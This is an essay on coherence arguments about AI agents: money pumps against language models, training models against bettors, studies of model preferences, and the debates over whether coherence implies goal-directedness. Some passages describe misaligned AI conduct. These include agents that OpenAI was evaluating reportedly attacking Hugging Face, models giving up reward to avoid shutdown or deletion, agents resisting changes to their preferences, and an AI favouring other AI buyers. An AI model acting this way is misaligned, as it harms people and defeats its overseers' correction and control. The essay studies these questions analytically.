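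Suppose A and B can't both be true, and a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.4 when asked whether A is true, 0.4 when asked about B, and 0.8 when asked about "A or B". These probabilities are consistent. But if the model always outputs the likelier answer, it will answer "no" to A, "no" to B, and "yes" to "A or B", which is a contradiction.

The same thing can happen when the answers are themselves probabilities. Suppose a model divides its weight among three forecasts of the mayoral election: 0.4 on Ann at 20 per cent and Bob at 50, 0.4 on Ann at 50 and Bob at 20, and 0.2 on both at 20. Its most likely answer for Ann is 20 per cent, which has a total weight of 0.6, and the same is true for Bob. But its most likely answer for the chance that either of them wins is 70 per cent. A bettor can buy one ticket on each candidate from the model for a total of 40 cents, sell it the combined ticket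 for 70, and keep 30 cents whoever wins.

Goldstein argues that choices fail in the same way. If a model gives equal weight to Alice's, Bob's and Carol's rankings, its choices will form a cycle, as their majority vote did, because each preference in the cycle has two thirds of the weight.

The argument assumes that the model's word probabilities respect the meaning of the sentences and that the model is uncertain which statement about probability or preference to make. Without this uncertainty, the model could avoid the problem by reporting a single coherent forecast. GPT-OSS-120B's steady answers suggest that a trained model can come close to such certainty. Its answers may still be incoherent, as GPT-OSS-120B's were, but next-word prediction doesn't make that incoherence inevitable.

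Goldstein also concedes that his results apply mainly to questions asked in separate sessions. Within a single conversation, a model has access to its earlier answers and can keep later ones consistent with them. This fits the near-perfect coherence that Andrews and Sarkar found when they asked everything at once. Goldstein suggests that a conversation might therefore count as an agent even if the underlying model doesn't. He also suggests that people might use money pumps to take resources away from a dangerous AI system. This would work only if the system judged each offer in isolation, and a dangerous system would probably keep a record of its trades.

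Dragonevskiy traces some incoherence to a different feature of training, which is that models learn from people who disagree. Suppose that 70 per cent of the formal writers in a model's training text and 30 per cent of the casual writers assert some claim, and the rest deny it. A perfect predictor of this text will give the claim a credence of 0.70 after a formal question and 0.30 after a casual one. Using casual language, a bettor can buy a ticket from it for 30 cents that pays one dollar if the claim is true, then sell the ticket back for 70 cents using formal language, and keep 40 cents whether or not the claim is true.

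The predictor is right to use style when predicting text, because style is evidence of who is writing. But rephrasing a question gives no evidence about the claim. More data or a larger model won't stop answers from changing with the question's style, since ordinary training never compares a model's answers to the same question in two styles. Dragonevskiy therefore proposes adding that comparison to training.

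### Training a model against a bettor

Dragonevskiy first measured four small models, three of them from the Qwen2.5 family, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters (the numbers set during training). Within a single question format, the models looked nearly coherent, and the median profit a bettor could guarantee against them was 0.024 or less. They did worse across formats. A bettor who compared answers to yes-or-no questions in Russian with answers to true-or-false questions in English made an average of 0.15 from the smallest Qwen model, 0.02 from the middle one and 0.06 from the largest. The largest model was consistent about capital cities but badly inconsistent about which of two mountains was higher or which of two rivers was longer.

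Low scores within a format can also mislead. The largest Qwen model was almost completely confident in nearly all its answers. A model that is certain of everything easily passes many coherence tests, so some of the Qwen model's apparent coherence was overconfidence.

The first experiment trained the smallest Qwen model to answer factual questions, with a penalty equal to the largest profit a bettor could guarantee by combining two tickets. The bettor looked for inconsistencies between a claim and its denial, and between two phrasings of the same question. On claims and denials new to the model, the median guaranteed profit was 0.003, compared with 0.33 for a model trained on the facts alone.

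But two of the four training runs collapsed. In one form of collapse that Dragonevskiy found, the model gave every claim a credence of 0.5. In the other, its credences were extreme and agreed with each other but no longer tracked the truth. A bettor who uses only logic can't exploit either kind of model, but both are useless as sources of information. The penalty rewards a model for being hard to exploit, and a model can easily achieve that by giving uninformative credences. Agents with imprecise credences can always protect themselves in a similar way, by offering less for every ticket.

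Dragonevskiy then added a penalty for squared error on claims whose truth was known. In ten new runs, the median profit from claims and denials averaged 0.0015, compared with 0.28 without the bettor or the new penalty. The profit from comparing formats fell from 0.12 to 0.04. Eight of the ten runs counted as stable, and accuracy on new facts was 85 per cent, compared with 83 per cent for the model trained on facts alone.

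To find out which penalty was responsible, Dragonevskiy also trained a model with the accuracy penalty but no bettor. It became somewhat more consistent about claims and their denials, but no more consistent across formats. The bettor therefore seems to have made the earlier model give the same answer to differently worded questions. In a further experiment, Dragonevskiy replaced the perfect bettor with a small neural network that received only prices and surface features of the questions, and had to find the profitable bets itself. The network learned to put 75 per cent of its stakes on genuine opportunities rather than decoys, and the model trained against it became about as coherent as the one trained against the perfect bettor.

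In all ten runs, training a model only against two-ticket bets also made it harder to exploit through three-ticket bets on transitivity, such as those that link "A is longer than B" and "B is longer than C" to "A is longer than C". This doesn't follow from the ladder of bettors, because training against two-ticket bets need not help against bets that combine three. The model may have improved because the transitivity questions used the same words as the training questions.

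The method is less reliable on larger models. One of four runs on the largest Qwen model collapsed. Four later runs with adjusted settings didn't, but that is too few to show the problem is solved. Nearly all the test questions came from the same templates as the training questions, and nobody has tried the method on free text or on a frontier model. The method also doesn't correct false beliefs that are consistent with each other, because a bettor who relies only on logic can't exploit someone who consistently believes the Earth is flat.

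### Four ways to test a model's preferences

Studies of models' choices seem to conflict. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues asked models to choose between paired statements about the state of the world, drawn from 510 outcomes in 30 categories. They reported that the choices fitted a utility function, were transitive and were stable when repeated, and that larger and more capable models were more coherent.

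Ajavi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, object that a utility function can often fit a fixed list of choices even if the preferences behind them don't extend to new cases. Suppose a model prefers a working generator to a bicycle, and an excellent generator to a merely working one. It should then prefer the excellent generator to the bicycle. If it chooses the bicycle, its preferences form a cycle.

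Researchers took statements from *Utility Engineering* and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, forming seven-step "ladders". They kept 100 ladders after checks by human reviewers and another model. They then had the model being tested choose between each step and each of 30 fixed statements, 20 times per pair and in both orders. Each pairing of a ladder with a fixed statement gives a seven-point curve of how often the model chose each version. A curve passes if it never falls as the versions get better.

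| Model | Curves that passed without reasoning | Curves that passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 80% |
| GLM-4.5 | 80% | 71% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25% | 58% |

Reasoning, where the model writes out its thoughts before it answers, helped all three GPT-5.4 models but made GLM-4.5 worse. Size made no consistent difference. GPT-5.4 did worse than the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini both with and without reasoning, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, a much weaker model, passed 60 per cent of the time. When Ajavi and colleagues asked models to compare the steps of a ladder directly, nearly all of them put the better version first more than 94 per cent of the time. So the models could usually recognise an improvement, but their choices between each version and a third option didn't always reflect it.

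The share of curves that failed the test is not the share of cases in which someone could run a money pump. A curve fails if the model chooses one version over the fixed statement 90 per cent of the time and the next, better version only 85 per cent of the time, even though the model prefers both to the fixed statement and so has no circle of preferences to exploit. The test is also lenient, because a completely flat curve passes. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, but its average curve hardly rose from the worst version to the best, and it had fewer curves with a reliable upward trend than any other model, so its score may partly reflect indifference to the changes.

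In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) used simpler options. They offered 12 models a choice between two portfolios, each described by an expected return and a standard deviation, and made them answer immediately with a single letter. No model chose a portfolio with a lower return and more risk than the alternative. On transitivity, where 1 is a perfect score, four models scored 1.000, seven scored at least 0.957, and Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.857.

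The same models did badly when something irrelevant changed. When both letters stood for the same portfolio, an unbiased agent should have picked each letter half the time, but Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemma 4 nearly always picked the same letter. Adding a third portfolio, worse than both others, also changed how strongly models favoured one of the original two. Scores on this test ranged from 0.12 to 0.92, where 0.5 corresponds to a threefold change in the odds.

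Buchanan and Foster point out that the bias towards a letter does no harm when the two portfolios are identical, and that it affects choices only when a model is close to indifferent. Before testing transitivity, they removed the bias by presenting each pair in both orders and combining the results. That is a sensible way to measure a model's preferences, but an exploiter can choose the order. Suppose an agent holds one of two almost equally good portfolios, and a broker keeps offering to swap it for the other for a small fee, always listing the swap first. If the agent's bias towards the first option outweighs the fee, it will pay for every swap. A model could therefore have a perfect score for transitivity and still lose money this way.

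Buchanan and Foster also changed these preferences by further training. They trained two versions of Llama 3.1, each towards a different attitude to risk, and each version's choices on new menus closely matched its target. The bias towards one letter almost vanished in both versions, but the effect of a worse third option shrank in one and grew in the other.

*Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) examines choices that affect the model itself. Eight models played a game in which they chose 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points. In five versions, choosing 3 also brought a penalty, such as shutdown, deletion or a loss of computing power, at a level from 0 to 10. In a sixth, choosing 2 earned the model free time. Each model played each version 50 times at every level.

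Only 5 of the 48 combinations of model and version met the researchers' standard for a coherent preference, which required a large and orderly change in behaviour as the level rose. Another 17 showed a weak change, and 26 showed no trade-off. But a model that takes the three points whatever the penalty isn't incoherent, because it was told to maximise points and an agent that cared only about points would do the same. Simple utility functions also fit the behaviour of Claude Opus 4.1, which gave up the points as soon as deletion was possible, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which gave them up only from about the middle of the scale.

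Some models did behave erratically, and 22 of the 48 combinations counted as unstable. But with 50 tries per level, small reversals could occur by chance even in these combinations. Mikaelson and colleagues mainly show that most of these models don't have strong and general preferences about their own treatment, which is different from having inconsistent ones.

The four sets of findings are therefore easier to reconcile than they look. A model can rank a fixed list consistently and still incorrectly rank an improved version of something on the list. It can also be almost perfectly transitive about portfolios, where two numbers describe everything that matters, and less consistent about politics or religion. The disagreement about model size is harder to reconcile. Ajavi and colleagues note that developers now often train small models on the output of large ones, so a model's size no longer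 shows how much capability went into making it.

### Errors that vary from one attempt to the next

*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) uses "incoherence" differently, to mean the share of a model's error that comes from variance. Variance is the part of the error that changes between repeated attempts at the same task, and bias is the part that stays the same. The paper reports that incoherence in this sense grows as models reason for longer and, in some settings, is greater for larger models. It therefore suggests that failures of advanced AI may look more like accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

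A model can be incoherent in either sense without being incoherent in the other. If it assigns a credence of 0.60 to rain and 0.60 to no rain every time it is asked, its answers have no variance, but a bettor can exploit them every time. The small inconsistencies of GPT-OSS-120B were mostly of this kind. Conversely, a model may solve a puzzle differently each time because the puzzle is hard, yet have perfectly consistent preferences between outcomes.

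The two senses overlap when a model trades. A model might price a ticket on rain at 40 cents in one session and 60 cents in the next, with no new evidence. Its prices within each session may be coherent, but someone who trades in both can buy at 40 and sell at 60.

Critics of the paper have objected that it overstates its case. One problem is that it measures incoherence as the share of a model's error that comes from variance, and that share can rise even when variance falls. Suppose one model has a squared error of 10, with 9 from bias and 1 from variance, and a better model has an error of 1.5, with 1 from bias and 0.5 from variance. The better model has half the variance, but its "incoherence" is 33 per cent instead of 10. Another problem is that inconsistent answers on hard tasks are weak evidence of whether a system has stable goals, since an agent with a fixed aim can still make unpredictable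 mistakes in pursuing it.

### Are the remaining inconsistencies ones that people can find?

The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models are more coherent. *Utility Engineering* suggests they are, and so does the link between coherence and accuracy in stock forecasts. But the trend is weak or absent among strong models. Andrews and Sarkar tested some of the leading models of 2026, including Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and all of them were less coherent than GPT-OSS-120B, which came out in August 2025. Each 2026 model answered the 14 questions only once per stock-day, but that was enough to distinguish nearly every pair of models.

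The newest models in *Incoherent Values?* are GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody has tested the preferences of models this recent in the same way. Buchanan and Foster used only models that answer without reasoning, some of them from 2024. Reasoning raised the scores of all three GPT-5.4 models, so Buchanan and Foster's results may understate how consistent a current system is when it reasons.

People can find the inconsistencies that these studies report, and can predict some of them. With four possible returns, anyone can add two probabilities and compare the total with a third. All but one of the open-weight models that Buchanan and Foster tested leaned towards the first option, so a seller would know to list his product first. Yudkowsky's claim that humans can't predict an advanced agent's inconsistencies is false of current models, though he would say that they aren't yet "sufficiently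 optimized".

Whether people could profit is less clear. A profit of a fifth of a cent per dollar would hardly cover the cost of trading, while 20 cents would attract bettors. A model that saw all the related bets together might leave them almost no profit. GPT-OSS-120B became nearly coherent when it answered the 14 questions in one session, with no further training. This supports Yudkowsky's view that a capable agent can repair incoherence that humans can see, but a person first had to put the questions together.

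These tests cannot measure how many inconsistencies people are unable to detect, because in every study researchers chose questions whose logical connections they already understood. A model that passed all of the tests would be safe from bettors who think of the same questions, but it could still have contradictory opinions about matters too complicated for anyone to check.

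## Does looking coherent to humans imply pursuing goals?

Suppose a future system passes every coherence test people can devise, and nobody can profit from its mistakes. Many people would then expect it to pursue goals, because an expected-utility maximiser sounds like something that wants high utility. This expectation relies on the informativeness premise, which is that knowing a system acts as an expected-utility maximiser helps people predict what it will do. Behaviour is goal-directed if it steers towards certain outcomes across varied circumstances, as a chess program heads for checkmate whatever its opponent plays.

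### A utility function for any behaviour

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued that any behaviour at all maximises some utility function. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, sets out his argument in order to answer it. Consider a creature that just twitches on the ground. Let *h* be the history of the world so far and *a* an action, and define

*U*(*h*, *a*) = 1 if *a* is what the creature actually does after *h*, and 0 otherwise.

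The creature scores 1 at every step and would score less by doing anything else, so it maximises *U*. (If the creature could prolong its life by twitching differently, the definition must also give it zero at every step after a wrong twitch.) The same construction works for a robot whose motors follow a random number generator, and for an agent that always picks the option labelled "A". So learning only that a system maximises the expected value of some utility function rules out no behaviour. One commenter calls *U* a "Texas sharpshooter" utility function, after the man who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the holes.

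Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem allows this because it doesn't restrict what counts as an outcome. In most stories about money pumps, the outcomes are things like cities or pizzas. But outcomes could also be entire histories of the universe. Only one history happens, so nobody can catch an agent choosing inconsistently between them.

A textbook money pump can be rational for an agent that cares when it has each item. Suppose an agent pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. Its preferences look circular. But suppose it gets 10 points for having a banana at noon, 10 for a carrot at one o'clock, 10 for an apple at two, and nothing for any other fruit at those times, and that each penny costs it a point. Its best plan is then to make all three swaps, which scores 30 − 3 = 27, compared with 18 for stopping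 after two, 9 for stopping after one, and 10 for keeping the apple throughout.

People do this too. Grace points out that someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home hasn't fallen for a money pump, because he wanted to spend time in Paris.

The example also complicates the definition of relative unexploitability, which counts only profits from an agent's inconsistencies. The fruit seller collects three pennies whatever the agent's reasons for trading, but whether he has exploited the agent depends on what the agent wants, which the three trades alone don't show.

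An agent that refuses every trade is a simpler case. No series of offers can take anything from it, so it is safe from every possible adversary at a tolerance of zero, as a rock would be. The agent could even be intelligent, modeling the world accurately and knowing how to bring about many outcomes, but never acting on that knowledge. Developers have little reason to build such an agent, but coherence doesn't rule it out.

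KataGo is the opposite case. It steers towards winning from an enormous range of positions, but a much weaker player can beat it with the ring trick. So a system can be unexploitable without pursuing goals, or exploitable despite pursuing a goal very effectively.

### Grace's force

Grace accepts that coherence doesn't entail goal-directed behaviour, but she thinks it makes such behaviour more likely. Shah's construction shows only that coherence rules out no behaviour. Pressure towards coherence could still make some kinds of behaviour much rarer.

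She also distinguishes the preferences that an observer can read into behaviour from the ones that produce it. She imagines two couples, each in a parked car. One couple is enjoying the rest. The other is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but the second couple will probably drive off once they settle the argument. Similarly, the twitching creature may have conflicting urges. If it can notice and resolve the conflict, its behaviour will change, even though an observer could have called the old behaviour coherent.

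In a more realistic case, an AI assistant agrees to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week, then upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The user ends up paying $6 and can't attend the morning classes that the upgrade was for. The assistant may have wanted this exact sequence of deals. But if it wants a good membership and a low price, and weighs the two differently in each comparison, it is wasting money by its own standards and has a reason to change.

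Grace thinks such losses could make agents more coherent through the pressures described in the avoidance premise, which come from developers, competitors and the agents themselves. She guesses that an agent that becomes more coherent will usually resemble its old self. If it was inconsistent about whether a red ball was worth ten blue balls or fifteen, it will probably settle on a figure such as twelve. It is much less likely to start wanting one particular sequence of red and blue balls, or to ride a dolphin. It will waste less on contradictory trades and get more of what it already wanted, so it will be more goal-directed.

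This is plausible for an agent that already has something like preferences. In the discussion of Grace's essay, Shah agreed that an agent with weak goals has a reason to start pursuing them consistently. He objected to the earlier step from being intelligent to having any goals at all. He could imagine a superintelligent expert system that didn't care about anything, and he questioned whether GPT-3, a 2020 language model, did. Grace replied that the force probably doesn't exist for agents with no goals, and that its strength for other agents is unclear. Shah agreed with that too, so little of the dispute remained.

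AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), written mainly by Grace, lists four conditions that an agent must roughly meet before it will reform itself:

- It can detect the inconsistency.
- It faces a large enough chance of real loss to make the problem a priority.
- It treats the loss as a reason to change, and doesn't conclude that losing money must be good because each trade was.
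- It is able to alter its own preferences.

The second condition limits how far human exploiters can push an agent toward coherence. Once no human can find the agent's remaining inconsistencies, any further pressure to remove them has to come from waste, from its developers or from other AI systems. Grace also notes that people are still inconsistent about the Allais paradox after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution, so the pressure toward coherence can be weak. AI systems may be easier to reform than people, though nobody has measured by how much.

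### A theorem about final states

Another reply to Shah restricts what the utility function can be about. In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, Wentworth and Lorell (2024) consider an agent that moves through states of the world in a fixed number of steps. The current state and the agent's action fully determine the next state, and the agent can choose its action based on the state and the time. Utility depends only on the state at the final time *T*.

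Let *V*(*S*, *t*) be the best final value that the agent can still reach from state *S* at time *t*. Working backwards from the end,

*V*(*S*, *t*) = max of *V*(*S*′, *t* + 1) over all states *S*′ that the agent can reach from *S* in one step.

A policy is optimal exactly when it always moves to an available state with the highest *V*. Suppose that from one state the policy moves to A when it could have moved to B, and that from another state, at the same time, it moves to B when it could have moved to A. The first choice is optimal only if *V*(A) ≥ *V*(B), and the second only if *V*(B) ≥ *V*(A). For both to be optimal, the final states that the policy reaches from A and from B must be equally valuable. If a chain of such reversals links all the final states, the policy can be optimal only if they all have the same value. Wentworth and Lorell prove that the policies with such a chain are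 exactly the ones with this restriction. Someone who follows one of these policies therefore either has no preference among the final states or sometimes fails to reach the best one available.

Their example is a policy of always staying put in a world where the agent can move from any state to any other. If it stays in Berkeley when it could go to San Francisco, Berkeley must be at least as good. But it would also stay in San Francisco when it could go to Berkeley, so the two must be equally good, as must every other pair of states.

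This policy behaves like the agent that refuses every trade. No adversary can exploit it, but unless it is indifferent between all outcomes, it is as incoherent as the theorem allows. So coherence does rule out some behavior when utilities concern only final states, but an agent can be unexploitable without this kind of coherence. Wentworth and Lorell consider it an advantage that their theorem doesn't involve trades or adversaries, because agents constantly face choices whether or not anyone is trying to exploit them.

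The theorem depends heavily on its setting. If the agent can also collect rewards along the way, any policy is optimal for some set of rewards, as in Shah's argument. The proof also fails if the agent is unsure which state it is in, as every real agent is. And the theorem doesn't show that the passenger who keeps paying $50 for circular taxi rides is making a mistake. For that, we have to assume that the passenger wants money, because the rides are optimal for someone who wants to end up with as little money as possible.

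We also can't detect this incoherence just by watching an agent, because the theorem compares choices made from two different states at the same moment, and an agent is only in one state at a time. Any single run is optimal for some values, since we can assign a value of 1 to the state where the agent ended up and 0 to all others. Developers could get around this by starting copies of a system from different states, but nobody can do this with a person.

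In the discussion of the theorem, a critic found it plausible that a maximiser whose utilities depend only on final states would be dangerous, but saw no argument that a superintelligence would be such a maximiser. The critic seems right, because the theorem assumes that the agent cares only about final states.

The restriction also excludes some ordinary aims. A novelist might want at least one person to read her book each year for the next thousand years. The world in the last year might contain no trace of whether this happened. A musician who wants to play a whole song wouldn't be satisfied with playing the final note and falsely remembering the rest.

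One compromise is to treat histories as the same outcome unless they differ in a way that is likely to matter to people or to other processes that select for results. Two random sequences of twitches then count as the same outcome, so Shah's construction no longer works. This fits the relative version well, because a human exploiter also cares about money and computing time, not exact sequences of twitches. But an AI system might care about distinctions that people ignore without violating any coherence theorem.

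### Ngo's health points

The AI researcher Richard Ngo doubts that anyone can yet say what it means for a real agent to be a coherent expected-utility maximiser. In a comment on Grace's essay, he objects that her reply to Shah depends on preferences inside the agent, but that she explains preferences in terms of what the agent tends to do. The preferences therefore still have to be inferred from behaviour, and any behaviour fits some utility function.

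Ngo compares utility to the health points in a computer game, where a character dies when its points reach zero. Someone could prove theorems about health points, such as that having more is always better. Injuries kill real people too, but doctors can't find a number of points inside a patient. Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI researcher, replied that theorems showing how to allocate patients and risks by health points would be a great advance, even if they left "damage" undefined. Ngo agreed that such a system might help doctors decide whom to treat first, but thought it would mislead anyone who used it to design an artificial liver.

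A bettor can check whether a system's prices are consistent, and calculate his guaranteed profit if they aren't, without knowing how the system works inside. But someone who wants to know what the system will try to do next year is in the position of the liver designer.

Two practical problems make coherent behaviour even harder to define. First, an agent never faces exactly the same choice twice. Someone who refuses an ice cream and accepts it a second later is, strictly, choosing between different options the second time, because one of them now includes the memory of having refused. We would usually still call that inconsistent, because such details rarely matter to people. Second, an agent's choices depend on its beliefs, which nobody can observe directly, and some beliefs, however bizarre, would make any limited record of behaviour sensible.

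### Where aims about outcomes could come from

In 2026 a defender of the coherence argument replied that Shah's objection leaves out how developers train AI systems. Reinforcement learning grades a system on later results, so it would eliminate an overwhelming preference for circular histories just as it would eliminate ordinary waste. The defender cited the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was evaluating, and argued that agents with arbitrary preferences over histories would have been too incoherent to carry it out.

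Another commenter answered that the argument has two parts. The first is that the agent cares about outcomes, for some reason. The second is that a highly capable agent that cares about outcomes will pursue them consistently, and probably seek resources along the way. Coherence arguments apply to the second part. Reinforcement learning is a good reason to believe the first, but that reason depends on how developers train systems, which could change.

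The same commenter imagined a pretend stock market run by teenagers who don't care about winning and only want the prices to show funny numbers. Such a market would be full of easy profits that nobody took. A third participant replied that these players would soon run out of money, and traders with consistent strategies would then set the prices. That is true if some of the players want money, which is again an assumption about goals.

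People also disagree about how much Yudkowsky assumes. *Foom and Doom 2* traces many of his views to an expectation that superintelligent AI will care only about future outcomes unless someone invents techniques to prevent this. A commenter on the post objects that Yudkowsky never says all of the AI's preferences will be about future outcomes.

The argument from training seems stronger to the extent that developers grade results. But agents with different aims can earn the same grade. Suppose one delivery robot has the goal of delivering parcels and another has learned to follow a route. If every training run uses open roads, both get the top grade. When a bridge closes, the first looks for another way across and the second stops at the barrier. You need to close a bridge to find out which robot you have. Offering it bets won't help, because neither robot needs to be exploitable.

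### What people could infer from failing to exploit a system

If people have tried hard to exploit a system and failed, they can conclude that they have no reliable plan for profiting from its inconsistencies. If the system also trades freely and visibly values some resource, such as money or computing time, they can conclude that it handles that resource consistently in the kinds of situations they tested. For example, it won't sell an hour of computing time for $2 and then buy it back for $3. An agent that refuses every trade gives no such evidence, because it never shows what it values.

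Much remains open:

- Conduct in untested situations. A system may be consistent about money and computing time, and inconsistent about matters on which nobody thought to offer it a choice.
- Conduct towards stronger agents. A more capable AI system might find a flaw that humans missed, as a program found KataGo's, and then profit from it or steer the system's behaviour.
- Which goals it has, if any. Consistent trading in computing time fits a system that wants to cure diseases, one that wants to win at chess and one that has merely learned good trading habits. A system with gaps in its preferences may also have no single utility function, as *There are no coherence theorems* pointed out.
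- How long its goals last. The axioms apply to preferences at one moment. An agent that foresees a change in its preferences has a reason to prevent it or to strike a bargain with its future self, but it may not foresee the change.

### Assuming coherence or admitting ignorance

In his last step, Yudkowsky goes from "we cannot predict its incoherence" to "we should model it as coherent". We could instead admit that we don't know how the system will behave in situations where nobody has tested it. The two approaches can lead to different forecasts even when neither predicts a mistake in any particular direction.

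Suppose a system runs a data centre for an owner who values an hour of computing time at $2. In thousands of trades with human buyers, it has never sold an hour for less. A far more capable AI now offers $1 an hour for a million hours, and nobody has tested how the system deals with such buyers.

Someone who models the system as coherent, with the same values as before, predicts that it will refuse. Someone who admits ignorance might think its lowest acceptable price for this buyer is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $4. The average of that range is also $2, so neither forecaster expects the system to undervalue its time, and both think it will probably refuse. But the second forecaster sees a one in four chance of a sale that would cost the owner $1 million, which is an expected loss of $250,000. A safeguard that costs $100,000 is therefore worth buying only on the second forecast.

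Even if we were certain that the system was coherent, we would need further evidence to predict a refusal, because the first forecast also assumes that the system's price doesn't depend on who is buying. A system that cares who gets its hours can consistently value an hour at $2 when dealing with humans and at 50 cents when dealing with other AI systems.

Assuming coherence guards against overconfident forecasts of particular mistakes, as Yudkowsky intended, but so does admitting ignorance, because a range centred on $2 doesn't favour a mistake in either direction. Admitting ignorance also makes little difference to the forecast when there is plenty of evidence. After thousands of consistent trades with human buyers, both forecasters would expect the system to refuse the next human who offered $1.
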